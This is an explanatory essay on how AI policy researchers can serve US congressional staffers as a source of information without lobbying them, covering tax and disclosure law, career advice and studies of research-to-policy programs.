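# Being a resource for congressional staffers rather than lobbying them in AI policy

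## What does being a resource mean, and where does lobbying begin?

"Being a resource" for the United States Congress means that a researcher answers staffers' questions quickly and accurately and does not press them for a vote or a bill. Staffers are the employees of members and committees who handle policy, meetings and drafting. Career guides recommend this approach to people who enter US AI policy from research. They usually contrast it with lobbying, in which a visitor makes an "ask", a specific request to sponsor a bill, change its text or vote a certain way.

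The distinction is less clear in law. Tax law and disclosure law define lobbying differently, but a person can lobby under either definition without asking for anything. Offering an opinion on a bill can be enough, and under disclosure law, just stating facts over the phone can be too.

### Why staffers need outside help

A member's personal office has a handful of people who work on policy. The chief of staff runs the office and answers to the member for its politics and budget. The legislative director supervises the policy work. Each legislative assistant covers several subjects, takes most of the meetings on them, briefs the member and works on bills. Legislative correspondents answer constituents' mail and often cover a minor issue or two. A researcher who writes to the office about AI will usually deal with a legislative assistant, who may also cover health care and agriculture.

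Committee staff work for a committee's majority or minority, and they specialize more than staffers in personal offices. They prepare hearings and draft much of the legislation. Personal office staffers call them to check technical claims or ask for contacts.

Staffers working on AI are short of both time and knowledge. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said staffers typically come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. One draft on frontier models then before the House ran to nearly 270 pages.

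*Building a 21st Century Congress*, a September 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, drew on interviews, surveys and focus groups with more than 140 people, including former members, staffers, scientists and lobbyists. Laura Manley, the project's director, told the House science committee that the consultations took 18 months. The study identified the core problem as a gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. One former staffer estimated that about 90 percent of the material reaching an office was unsolicited. Staffers said the best outside material was short, timely, consistently offered and written for its audience.

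In *The Congressional Futures Office*, from a separate Belfer project, Tudor and Warner (2019) argued that Congress lacks "absorptive capacity" rather than technical expertise. Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They drew on more than 40 interviews and a review of earlier research. Expertise was plentiful, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm inside the Library of Congress, produced 11,100 reports and other products at Congress's request in 2017 alone. But Congress had fewer people to read them, because the staff of the House and Senate science committees shrank by 42 percent between 1985 and 2015.

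The staffing figures are firmer evidence than the interviews. Neither project interviewed a random sample, and people who agree to talk about science advice for Congress probably think Congress needs more of it. But the interviews agree with a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior staffers called access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise "very important", while 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had (Kornberg and Kinsella, *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, 2023).

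If the bottleneck is how much information offices can absorb, a short answer to a question somebody has already asked is more useful than another unrequested white paper, which only gives them more to read. That is the best reason for being a resource. But Tudor and Warner wanted a new body inside Congress to close the gap, rather than outsiders. They thought outside groups were too far from an office's daily work to know what it needed, and they noted that offices often use technical analysis to justify positions they have already taken.

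Congress once had a resource of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. At its height, OTA employed about 200 people, two-thirds of them researchers. Over two decades it produced some 750 studies, which described where scientists agreed and disagreed and the probable effects of each policy option, but never made explicit recommendations. OTA's experts then remained available for hearings and follow-up questions.

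The Belfer Center credits the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) with a large cut in planned federal spending on synthetic fuels. The Carter administration had proposed $86 billion for making these fuels from coal. OTA reported in 1982 that they were a less certain way to reduce oil imports than other options, and Congress cut more than $60 billion from the plan. Oil prices were also falling in those years, so the report is unlikely to be the only reason for the cut.

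OTA had weaknesses. By the early 1990s, a typical assessment took 18 months and cost $500,000 in direct expenses. The office also mostly served a few powerful committee chairs, so it had few defenders when the new Republican majority sought cuts in 1995. Congress stopped funding it that year.

The agencies that remained were slower or shallower on new technology. CRS mostly compiles existing written work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, started a science and technology team in 2019, and according to Transformer that team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. In the team's first months, a Senate staffer working on facial recognition told Tudor and Warner that GAO would need six to eight months just to staff a study. "So I'm doing my own research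 for now," the staffer said. A researcher who takes a staffer's call that week can help much sooner than a two-year assessment could.

### What "without an agenda" can mean

Advisers often add that help should come "without an agenda". This can mean that the researcher isn't asking for anything, that they have no financial stake in what Congress does, or, most strictly, that they have no view on the policy at all.

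Suppose a nonprofit researcher has published essays in favor of licensing the most powerful AI models. A legislative assistant emails to ask which companies train such models, and the researcher sends an accurate list within the hour. The researcher makes no request and owns no shares in any of the companies, but does want Congress to pass a licensing law. Even when the work is honest, that preference may affect which borderline company the researcher includes or which caveat comes first.

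Someone can also have a financial stake without asking for anything. Hammond pointed out in Transformer that Nvidia employs plenty of chip experts and earns its revenue from the sales that chip rules govern. If an Nvidia engineer answered a staffer's question accurately and requested nothing, the staffer would still have reason to check the answer.

Some programs that describe people as resources also tell them to ask for something. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Connect Resource Manual* (2012) prepared health grantees for meetings on Capitol Hill and aimed to "position them as resources to policymakers". It also told them to bring a request, because offices expect one. The request had to be nonlegislative. One group, for example, asked a senator to speak at a graduation.

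Staffers who spoke to the Belfer Center disagreed about how much a source's bias matters. Some were content to use biased sources as long as they knew the bias and could allow for it. Others doubted that colleagues without technical training could do so, particularly junior staffers and on issues that do not split along party lines. AI policy often does not. Few people spend years on a policy question without forming a view, so a researcher who follows the advice will seldom be strictly free of an agenda. It is more realistic to expect researchers to tell staffers what their view is.

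### Tax law: a view on specific legislation

Many research institutes and universities are 501(c)(3) organizations, which can receive tax-deductible donations and may lobby within limits. A 501(c)(4) organization may lobby freely on issues related to its mission, but its donors can't deduct their gifts.

Public charities can choose how to measure their lobbying. Under the older test, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, but Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2018) notes that this test does not clearly define lobbying. A Treasury account in Tax Notes explains that Congress had concerns about the test and in 1976 added section 501(h), an alternative that lets a charity spend up to a set percentage of its budget on influencing legislation. Charities that choose section 501(h) also get precise definitions of lobbying.

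*Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a Treasury regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines direct lobbying. A communication with a member of Congress or a staffer is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Specific legislation includes a proposal that nobody has introduced yet, if the organization supports or opposes it. In one of the regulation's examples, an organization can give a state legislator a paper on the state's environmental problems without lobbying, because the paper takes no position on any bill.

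Two exceptions matter most to researchers:

- **Nonpartisan analysis, study or research.** The work may reach a conclusion, even about a bill, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The organization may not direct it only at people on one side, and it may not directly urge readers to contact legislators.
- **Technical advice.** This covers replies to a written request from a governmental body or committee. The request must come in the name of the body, and the reply must be open to all its members. The reply may include recommendations if the body asked for them or if they relate directly to what it asked for.

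People can misread the technical-advice exception because a request from a staffer is not the same as a request from a committee. In another of the regulation's examples, an aide to a "Senator Doe" reads an organization's editorial and writes to ask for more information. The organization replies with a letter that takes a view on specific legislation. That letter is direct lobbying unless another exception covers it, even though the senator's office wrote first.

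Private foundations face much tighter lobbying rules than public charities, and some pass those rules on to their grantees. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation told its grantees not to discuss or answer questions about specific legislative proposals during meetings it sponsored. Anyone working under such terms would have to decline many of the questions staffers most want answered.

### Disclosure law: communications about legislation

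The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations and firms that lobby for pay to register and report once they do enough of it, but doesn't limit how much they can lobby. Its text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, defines a "lobbying contact" as an oral or written communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about the formulation, modification or adoption of federal legislation, including legislative proposals. Covered officials include congressional staffers. An organization whose employees lobby for it counts as its own client.

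That definition doesn't require the speaker to take a view, so it covers more than the tax test, though a list of exceptions narrows it. Testimony to a committee is exempt, as is anything the author makes available to the public. The exception closest to being a resource covers information "provided in writing in response to an oral or written request" for specific information, so a researcher who gets the request by phone still has to answer in writing to qualify.

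A person becomes a "lobbyist" by making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period, so a single contact does not require registration. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) sets the quarterly money threshold at $16,000 in lobbying expenses for an organization with in-house lobbyists and $3,500 in income from the client for a lobbying firm. The House's *Notices and Announcements* (2026) states that these figures hold until January 1, 2029. An organization has 45 days to register once it has a lobbyist and exceeds its money threshold.

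For a full-time researcher, 20 percent of a quarter is about 13 working days, more than answering occasional emails will take. But lobbying activities also include research and preparation intended, at the time the work is done, for use in lobbying contacts. Under the House guidance, an exempt communication also counts if it supports a later contact that is not exempt.

### A worked example: which models would the bill cover?

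Suppose a legislative assistant in the House has a draft bill on frontier AI. The bill applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The assistant emails a researcher at a 501(c)(3) institute that has chosen the 501(h) test and asks which current models the bill would cover.

The researcher could reply with facts alone. Suppose the leading developers have disclosed how much computing they used, and most of their models from the past year, including some of the most capable, fall below 10^26 operations. Suppose also that outside estimates had put several of those models above that threshold. The assistant would then learn from the reply that the draft misses most of the year's models, and that a list based on the outside estimates would overstate the draft's reach.

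A fuller reply could add alternatives. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more models, including some well behind the frontier. A test based on the developer's revenue would cover large companies however little computing power they used, but would miss a small company with a strong model. The researcher describes these effects without favoring any option. In a third version of the reply, the researcher urges the office to change the threshold to 10^25.

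| Reply | Tax law (501(h) test) | Disclosure Act, in writing | Disclosure Act, by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | Not lobbying: it reflects no view on the bill | Not a lobbying contact: it answers a specific request | Lobbying contact |
| Alternatives, none favored | Not lobbying, if the comparison does not steer | Not a contact if the staffer asked for alternatives; doubtful otherwise | Lobbying contact |
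| Urges 10^25 | Direct lobbying, unless it qualifies as nonpartisan analysis | Probably a contact: the staffer asked for information, not advice | Lobbying contact |

The email asking for 10^25 would fall outside tax law's definition of lobbying if it came with a full and fair account of the case for other thresholds, but not if it were only a one-line recommendation. The technical-advice exception doesn't apply because the request came from one office. The same advice could have been exempt under tax law if the committee itself had written to the institute to ask which threshold it recommended.

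All of these replies are legal, and on their own they have little effect on the institute. Under tax law, the recommendation makes some staff time count toward the institute's lobbying limit. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, one phone call is one contact, which is far from enough to require registration.

The facts-only email is not lobbying under either law, but it may still change the bill. The assistant had perhaps assumed that a threshold of 10^26 would cover the most capable models from every leading company. Now the office knows that the threshold would miss several of them, and it has to decide whether to lower the number, drop computing power as the test or accept a narrower law. The researcher influenced that decision without recommending anything, partly by choosing what to include. If the reply had listed only the models above the threshold, using the public estimates, it would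 have looked just as factual, and the office might have left the draft unchanged. In this invented case, the key figures also come from companies the bill might regulate, and the assistant would want to know that before showing the figures to the member.

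## What does AI policy career advice tell researchers to do?

The advice to be a resource comes from scientific societies, which have long prepared researchers for meetings on Capitol Hill. AI policy career guides seldom give this advice explicitly, but they recommend most of what it involves, such as earning officials' trust, writing briefly and following up. The scientific societies that do give it usually tell researchers to make a request at the meeting as well.

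### The advice in science societies

In 1992 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) published *Working with Congress*, a handbook by William G. Wells Jr. for scientists and engineers. Its best-known part is a list of rules, which AAAS excerpted from the second edition as Wells's *Seventeen Cardinal Rules for Working with Congress*. Some of the rules describe being a resource without using the phrase. A staffer told Wells that visitors should "have something to offer", such as good advice or useful contacts. Staffers also wanted "nuggets" for members' speeches and hearing remarks, not "a ten-page memo with forty-five appendices", as one committee staff director put it.

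But Wells also told scientists to put their request "on the table right away". One senator recalled a group of scientists who visited for 20 minutes without making clear why they had come. Wells told readers with a hidden agenda to read Machiavelli instead. The handbook recommends both offering help and stating requests, because an office can use advice better when it knows what the adviser wants.

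Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, combines being a resource with lobbying. Its *Congressional Meetings 101* tells visitors to think beforehand about how they could serve as a resource to the office, such as by answering constituents' questions about a type of research or introducing the office to experts. The meeting itself is about an ask, such as more money for the National Institutes of Health. Visitors offer help at the end, and only if they have thought of a way to be useful. A primer from the American Historical Association (2026) similarly asks visitors to be "an honest broker of information" in a 15-minute meeting where they also make a case and state an ask.

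*Recommended Practices for Science Communication with Policymakers*, by Suhay, Cloyd and colleagues, has more research behind it than the other science guidance. It draws on interviews with 22 members of Congress and 20 staffers, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. It treats becoming a resource as one legitimate reason to contact an office, alongside giving technical advice, seeking funding and advocating for a policy. It recommends that researchers make their reason plain from the start, so a researcher may visit an office just to begin a relationship, but should say so.

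In a 2025 letter, part of Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, a former Senate Commerce Committee staffer distinguished scientists who lobby for research funding from those who become trusted sources of technical and policy information. The former staffer approved of both and named AI among the subjects on which congressional staffers need help understanding "what is known and unknown".

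### What AI policy guides recommend

Guidance specific to AI is newer. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong conversation about work that began in 2023, the interviewer said they knew of few public resources on this kind of outreach.

*AI policy in the US government*, the main guide to the field from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, never explicitly tells readers to be a resource rather than lobby. It comes closest when it explains that policymakers lack time to become experts on everything, so "they rely heavily on people they trust". It recommends briefing people clearly and following up reliably. However, this advice is for people who want government jobs, and much of it is about working with colleagues. An outside researcher could adopt the same habits, but the guide does not say whether to make policy requests of staffers.

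Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, addressed outsiders more directly in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He expected Congress to legislate on AI after something went wrong, and thought members would then pick up existing ideas from sources they knew and trusted. He therefore advised researchers to publish detailed proposals, let critics test them and get to know the people who will decide. Klein estimated that on any issue "seven people end up mattering", and said researchers should find out who those people listen to, identify the members likely to lead on AI and keep those members' staff informed.

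Klein's friends who feared that AI could kill everyone often had not read the AI speech by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Some did not know who Representative Ted Lieu was. Policymakers were relying heavily on the people building the systems. Klein advised researchers to try to get their best speakers into the forums Schumer was planning, and to make sure Schumer's staff knew whom to listen to. He did not suggest that they hide their fears or become neutral.

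*The US AI policy landscape*, published by 80,000 Hours in November 2025, gives a further reason to start early. It advises readers to build expertise and connections before a "policy window" opens, meaning a short period, often after a crisis, when a stalled law can pass. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, which is too little time for a stranger to earn an office's trust. When COVID-19 arrived, people who had worked on biosecurity for years very quickly became trusted advisers. Preparing early is a risk because a window may never open, or may open after the staffers a researcher knows have left. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years should specialize in AI sooner.

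80,000 Hours also recommends advocacy as a career for people who are suited to it. *AI safety advocacy* describes the work as mostly finding shared interests and building coalitions around them, partly through trusted relationships.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, hosts a two-part series of advice from about a dozen policy professionals. The first post in the series, *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, contains support for both lobbying staffers and being a resource for them. In one example, a think tank doubted the common claim that China was far outspending the United States on AI and produced a better estimate. According to the post, the claim then stopped being a talking point. This is close to being a resource, since people on any side could use the estimate.

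Yet the post also warns that powerful people are too busy to turn vague proposals into policy. It advises researchers to bring "shovel-ready" recommendations, meaning that a particular official has the authority to carry them out and the details are settled. "Fund AI safety research" would not qualify unless it named the amount, the projects and the criteria for choosing them, which would make it very nearly an ask. The post acknowledges that the speakers had unusually successful careers, so their methods may work less often than their stories suggest.

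### Todd Moss's private memos

In 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps technology experts enter government, published *How to shape policy from outside government*, an interview with Todd Moss. Moss, a former State Department official, runs the Energy for Growth Hub, a nonprofit that works on energy poverty. His examples come from energy and foreign aid, but Horizon offered them as guidance for people entering technology policy.

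Moss had worked at the Center for Global Development, a think tank whose standard product was a paper full of regression tables, but never saw a regression table at the State Department. Officials there received a steady stream of summaries, usually a page or less, containing only what they needed to make a decision. Moss concluded that plenty of good analysis already existed and that officials needed someone to translate it. Officials also had a few urgent questions, and research that answered none of them was "irrelevant".

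Most of Moss's policy work now consists of private one- and two-page memos, each tailored to one reader "to get them to do a particular thing". The memos are short, timely and about a problem the official already has, so they fit most of the description of being a resource, except that they come with a request. If Moss sent one to a Senate staffer to change a bill, it could well count as lobbying.

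Moss's account of the US Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency, shows how help and persuasion can mix. Moss and a colleague, Ben Leo, took the idea for the agency first to Senator Bob Corker, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Corker stood up in the first meeting, called it "a terrible idea" and explained why. Moss and Leo worked on his objections and returned. By the third conversation, Corker's staffer was suggesting improvements. The office knew from the start that they wanted something, but kept talking to them because they answered its objections and let the plan change. Moss says the failure rate over his career has nonetheless been "huge".

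### Working habits

Suppose a committee staffer emails a researcher on Tuesday afternoon to ask how much it costs to train a frontier AI model, because a member of the committee will question a witness the next morning.

A congressional office that asks for help needs the reply that evening, and Suhay and colleagues tell researchers to respond right away. If part of the answer needs more work, the researcher can send the reliable part first and say when the rest will follow. Timing also matters for unrequested help. Wells quotes a committee staff director who received a good set of suggestions two days after the committee had finished with the bill, but could have used them three months earlier, when it was in subcommittee.

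A few sentences are enough, with the cost stated in the first. The researcher can attach a longer analysis for anyone who wants to check it. Staffers often look for signs that they can trust a document. Suhay and colleagues mention citations, information about funders and a full report behind the one-page version.

If estimates differ, the reply should give a range and the main reason for it. For example, some may count only the computing for the final training run, while others include salaries and failed experiments. The witness at a hearing might publicly correct a single confident figure, even though it would be easier to read out. Kaptchuk, in *Mastering the Congressional Meeting* (2018), warns that even an honest mistake may ruin a source's credibility with an office. Saying "I don't know" and offering to find out is better than guessing.

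The staffer may then ask how chip prices will change, or whether a new tax credit would help small developers. A machine-learning researcher should probably refer both questions to a better expert. The referral helps the staffer and protects the researcher's reputation on the questions they can answer. Suhay and colleagues extend this advice to policy recommendations. They say researchers who are not experts in evaluating policies should not recommend one as experts, but can give an opinion as citizens if they make clear that they are doing so. Many technical researchers in AI policy would find this hard to follow, because staffers often want to know what the researcher would do.

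Serving both parties takes deliberate effort. *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (Kirshenbaum, 2025) reports on interviews with 30 senior congressional staffers, in which staffers from both parties complained that scientists go mainly to Democratic offices. When Kirshenbaum worked in the Senate, visiting scientists seldom mentioned meetings with Republicans, even those from their own states. A researcher can choose different examples for each party, perhaps jobs in one office and consumer safety in another, but should give both the same cost estimate and caveats.

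Confidentiality is hard to get right. A staffer's question can reveal what a member is planning, and Moss warns that publicity can close a channel permanently. Yet Moss also recommends building alliances by passing along news of what other agencies are doing. This could easily backfire with congressional offices, since a staffer who hears about another office's plans may worry that their own will be shared too. Other experts also can't criticize advice given in private. One compromise is to publish the analysis without mentioning the office or its question.

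Following up mostly means keeping promises. Wells advises visitors to make sure they can meet a commitment before offering it. After that, an occasional update is welcome if it bears on the staffer's work, but someone who asked one question about training costs probably doesn't want a weekly newsletter.

These habits only help once a staffer thinks to write to the researcher. None of the 30 people Kirshenbaum interviewed would call a scientist first with a question about science. They turned to party leaders, colleagues and industry lobbyists. So a researcher will usually have to request the first meeting and will need a reason for it.

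### When to bring an ask

Gabe Kaptchuk spent a summer in Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress, a fellowship program that places technologists in Congress. Kaptchuk calls bringing a specific ask "by far the most important piece of advice", and says most visitors don't follow it. One warning sign is a visitor who hopes their group "can be a resource to you as things develop". This leaves the staffer, who has less time and probably knows less about the subject, to work out what the office should do.

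The criticism is fair, but it applies more to empty offers of help than to actual help. A researcher who brings a one-page explanation of a clause the office is struggling with gives the staffer something to use that day. Kaptchuk's experience was also limited to a couple of months in one office.

The MIT Communication Lab agrees with Kaptchuk in its guide to Hill meetings. It tells visitors to open with their ask, give bill numbers and check that the member sits on the right committee. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, goes further in its *US Lobbying Guide* for ordinary constituents. Its sample half-hour meeting has ten minutes on the problem, five on the ask and ten for questions and relationship-building. PauseAI advises visitors who have no bill to support to ask for something else, such as for the member to make AI safety a priority. It also advises repeating the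 ask in a thank-you email and again two weeks later.

PauseAI tells its readers that they do not need expertise, which is right for its purpose. Constituents who visit an office can show staffers what voters want, and a clear ask does this well. But staffers consult researchers for facts. If a researcher accompanied every factual answer with a reminder about the same bill, staffers would have reason to wonder whether the researcher had chosen the facts to support it.

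A researcher who requests a first meeting should tell the staffer why they asked for it. A modest request works well, such as asking the member to put one question to an agency, and Kaptchuk recommends starting small with an office that has no history on the issue. Once they have a relationship and the staffer writes with a question, the researcher should usually answer it without adding a recommendation. The researcher can send a recommendation separately or give one when the staffer asks.

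The stage of the legislation matters more than how well the researcher and the staffer know each other. While an office is still deciding whether to regulate models by computing power, it can use a comparison of the options. When a committee is about to vote on a bill with a badly drafted definition, the office needs replacement text, and a general offer of help is nearly useless. A researcher who stays silent at that point to appear neutral may miss the opportunity they spent years preparing for.

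The right approach also depends on the employer. Staffers expect a campaign group to ask for something. A think tank that wants calls from both parties has more to lose by pressing for one side's bill, and its tax status or funders may restrict it further. But the type of organization doesn't fully determine what a researcher can do. Moss's nonprofit makes private requests all the time, and a researcher at a campaign group can still send a staffer an accurate list of training costs, as long as the staffer knows who employs the researcher.

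## Does answering staffers' questions change what Congress does?

Answering staffers' questions can help an office get more done on an issue it already cares about, and one experiment in Congress suggests that it can change how offices write bills. There is much less evidence that it changes votes or produces better laws.

### Help as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their effort on members of Congress who already agree with them. This long puzzled political scientists, because lobbyists should concentrate on undecided members if lobbying works by changing minds. Buying votes doesn't explain much either. One careful study of campaign contributions estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill for an extra $180 each, which is implausibly cheap. Congressional offices also often seek out think tanks that have no campaign money to give.

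Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed the simpler explanation that lobbying helps members act on goals they already share with the lobbyist. Members care about several issues at once, progress on any of them takes work, and their offices are short of time. Lobbyists supply information, political intelligence and labor, which lets these members do more. Hall and Deardorff call this a "matching grant" because the help achieves little unless the office also puts in work.

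Suppose a legislative assistant has 60 hours to spend on two bills, one on reporting AI accidents and one on rural broadband. The member cares about both equally, so each gets 30 hours. Each section of the AI bill takes ten hours to research and draft, and each section of the broadband bill takes five. The assistant can finish three sections of the AI bill and six of the broadband bill.

Now suppose a researcher starts answering the assistant's technical questions, so that each section of the AI bill takes only five hours. Nobody in the office has changed their mind about anything, but the assistant can finish six sections in the same 30 hours instead of three. Or the office could stop at three and spend the 15 hours it saved on broadband, in which case the researcher has indirectly helped a broadband bill.

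In a second office, the member has no interest in AI and the staff spend no time on it. The researcher's help would halve the work of writing each section of a bill there too, but the staff aren't writing one, so the help would be of no use. A third office opposes the AI bill and might use the researcher's answers to write a better speech against it.

Answering staffers' questions strengthens allies more than it converts opponents. This is awkward for researchers who want to be neutral, because even if they answer every office with equal care, most of the offices that write to them about AI will already be working on it, and those offices gain the most.

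The theory also undermines the contrast between being a resource and lobbying, because Hall and Deardorff's definition of lobbying doesn't require asking for anything. They describe lobbying as closer to a gift than a trade, and they count think tanks that "educate" members among the groups whose access they want to explain. On this account, a researcher who avoids making requests so as not to be a lobbyist still does much of what lobbyists do, the main difference being that lobbyists choose whom to help.

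Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who campaigns against the influence of money in politics, saw a danger in this. According to a passage by Matt Yglesias in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), Lessig argues that help isn't equally available on every issue, so members drift toward the parts of their agenda that wealthy interests also support, without anyone taking a bribe. In the example above, the member might spend more than half of the 60 hours on AI simply because each hour now achieves more. Rural broadband would get less time because no one had offered to help with it.

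Newer research on Congress fits the claim that groups mostly work with allies. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a draft study of four policy areas, found that conservative groups were more likely to lobby members from more conservative districts. It estimated that lobbying had only modest effects on votes. However, the study used campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts, so it offers little evidence about researchers, who seldom contribute to campaigns.

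The theory assumes that members already know what they want, which fits AI less well because many offices have not yet decided. A researcher who explains the options to such an office may influence its goals as well as help with its work. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbying sometimes changes preferences, though they think this is uncommon.

### A randomized trial in Congress

Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested organized help of this kind in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), the first randomized trial of how to increase Congress's use of research. The trial, which began in 2019 and dealt with child and family policy, randomly assigned each of 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to either a program called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration or a control group.

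In the program, a trained policy associate first met a staffer for a "needs assessment" to find out what the office was working on and what evidence it lacked. The organizers then matched the office with researchers who knew the subject, trained them and brought them in to meet the staffer. After these "rapid response" meetings, the researchers could write fact sheets, speak at briefings or comment on draft bills if the office asked. They were not allowed to lobby, and their training covered the lobbying rules.

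Control offices received publicly available research materials but no meetings, so the trial compared personal help with roughly what an office gets when someone emails it a policy brief. Researchers in the control group received a standard set of training materials.

Crowley and colleagues surveyed staffers before the program and again about six months later, asking how much the office valued research for different purposes. They also read the bills the offices introduced in the six months after the program began, looking for language about research. The offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation in that time. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those contained research language.

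| Outcome | Program offices compared with control offices | Uncertainty given in the paper's main text |
|---|---|---|
| Value of research for understanding issues | 7% higher | p = 0.04 |
| Value of research for making specific policy decisions | No significant difference | p = 0.77 |
| Value of research for defending or attacking existing proposals | No significant difference | p = 0.36 |
| Introduced a child and family bill with research language | 23.30% more offices | No p-value or interval |
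| Introduced a child and family bill without research language | 20.76% fewer offices | No p-value or interval |
| Introduced any child and family bill | No difference | No p-value or interval |

The survey result is the weaker of the two positive findings. The p-value is barely under the usual 0.05 cutoff, and the respondents knew whether researchers had been visiting them. People who have just had several helpful meetings with scientists may well say kinder things about science.

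The result for bills is more interesting because it measures something the offices did. Two years later, the organizers wrote in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the difference was statistically significant, but the estimate is still imprecise. The percentages in the original paper imply that the analysis covered 92 offices, 60 of which introduced a child and family bill with research language. If the two groups were equal in size and the 23.30 means percentage points, about 77 percent of program offices introduced such a bill, against 54 percent of control offices, a gap of about 11 offices. A simple 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 42 points, so the true effect could be very large or barely noticeable.

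More research language in bills doesn't mean better laws. A bill could count as a success by citing a study or just calling for a new one, even if the bill was badly designed and the study was weak. The measure would also have excluded a well-designed bill that had no such language.

The trial also does not show that answering staffers' questions leads to more laws, because it covered bills that offices introduced, and most introduced bills never pass. The organizers point out that, over 30 years, federal behavioral health bills that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not. But offices that cite evidence may also have more experienced staff or more powerful members, so Congress might have passed their bills without the citations.

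The trial is only weak evidence against the subsidy theory, under which offices with extra help should get more done. Offices that got help were no more likely than the others to introduce a child and family bill, but 92 percent of all the offices introduced at least one, so there was almost no room for an increase. The offices might have used the help to write the same bills faster or in more detail, which this measure would not have detected.

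The offices had all agreed to take part, so they were probably more open to researchers than the average office. That matters less for someone who plans to answer staffers who write to them, because those staffers have volunteered too.

### What the program required of researchers

Offices readily accepted the offer of help. In an account for the William T. Grant Foundation, which helped pay for the trial, Crowley and Scott describe how a team of researchers met a 48-hour deadline for a request that arrived the day before Thanksgiving. The organizers had recruited researchers with overlapping expertise so that someone would always be free, but offices still often wanted more help than those available could give.

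*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier pilot in which ten congressional offices made 79 requests and about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours responding. That is less than four hours per request, but it doesn't include the time the program's own staff spent finding the offices, arranging the meetings and passing on the requests. A researcher working alone would have to do that work too.

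The program was also meant to create lasting relationships between researchers and staffers, and it seems to have failed at this. For *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*, Guillot Wright and Oliver observed 24 of the trial's meetings and interviewed 17 people from congressional offices, 23 researchers and five program staff. People in the offices mostly liked the program, though many found it "overwhelming" to have so many researchers in the room. Some wanted more specific policy proposals than they received.

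Guillot Wright and Oliver found no evidence of long-term relationships between researchers and staffers. The staffers' relationships were with the program's employees, who had arranged the first meeting and kept in touch afterwards. One researcher wondered whether the work "disappears into the ether of the Hill". Guillot Wright and Oliver also concluded that staffers' attitudes to evidence had not changed, which conflicts with the 7 percent increase in the survey. The survey had a control group and more respondents, but the interviews allowed follow-up questions. The survey effect was also small, so relying on it would be unwise.

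This suggests that AI researchers build relationships with staffers by answering their emails directly. An expert who supplies material through a think tank's government affairs team may help the staffer's office a good deal, but the staffer will probably call that team next time.

### Whose answers staffers use

Whether an accurate answer has any effect may depend on who gives it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures. In the first, an advocate for veterans briefed randomly chosen legislators on pending veterans' bills, and a nonpartisan staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave others the same information. Legislators cosponsored 16.3 percent of the bills when they had no briefing, 13.5 percent when the advocate briefed them and 26.7 percent when the staffer did.

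Much of the staffer's apparent advantage came from a chance difference in which bills each person was assigned. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of the staffer's briefings to about 4 percentage points, and the advocate's briefings still had no detectable effect. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly any legislators tweeted, with or without a briefing, so those experiments are weak tests of whether briefings work.

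The first experiment involved only one advocate and one staffer, and the staffer may just have been better at briefing people. But the result is what one would expect if legislators discount facts from people who want something. It is unclear how they would treat an outside researcher, who has no client but isn't a colleague either.

Kirshenbaum's interviews with senior congressional staffers are fairly discouraging about this. Nearly all the staffers called others before scientists, and ranked experts from universities, think tanks and nonprofits below party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists. One of them said, "Even on issues that are not partisan, you're still working for one side."

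Their reasons had little to do with the quality of the research. Staffers hear from strangers all day and have no time to check what each one says. One legislative assistant guessed that 95 percent of the visitors who announced a crisis weren't telling the truth. Staffers therefore rely on people they know, or friends of those people. The scientists who had influenced them most were often those who had kept in touch over the years and dealt with both parties, rather than the most famous. Industry lobbyists have an advantage because keeping in touch is their job.

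One staffer with a strong science background thought scientists should "invest a little bit more in lobbying". Kirshenbaum recommended that scientists coordinate better, because when several experts visit separately with different messages, the staffer has to reconcile them. Both recommendations involve more than waiting for staffers to call.

However, these were senior people with large networks. Kirshenbaum found that staffers early in their careers more often use the Congressional Research Service or search the internet. They have fewer people to call, so a researcher might more easily become someone they call, but they also have less say over what the office does.

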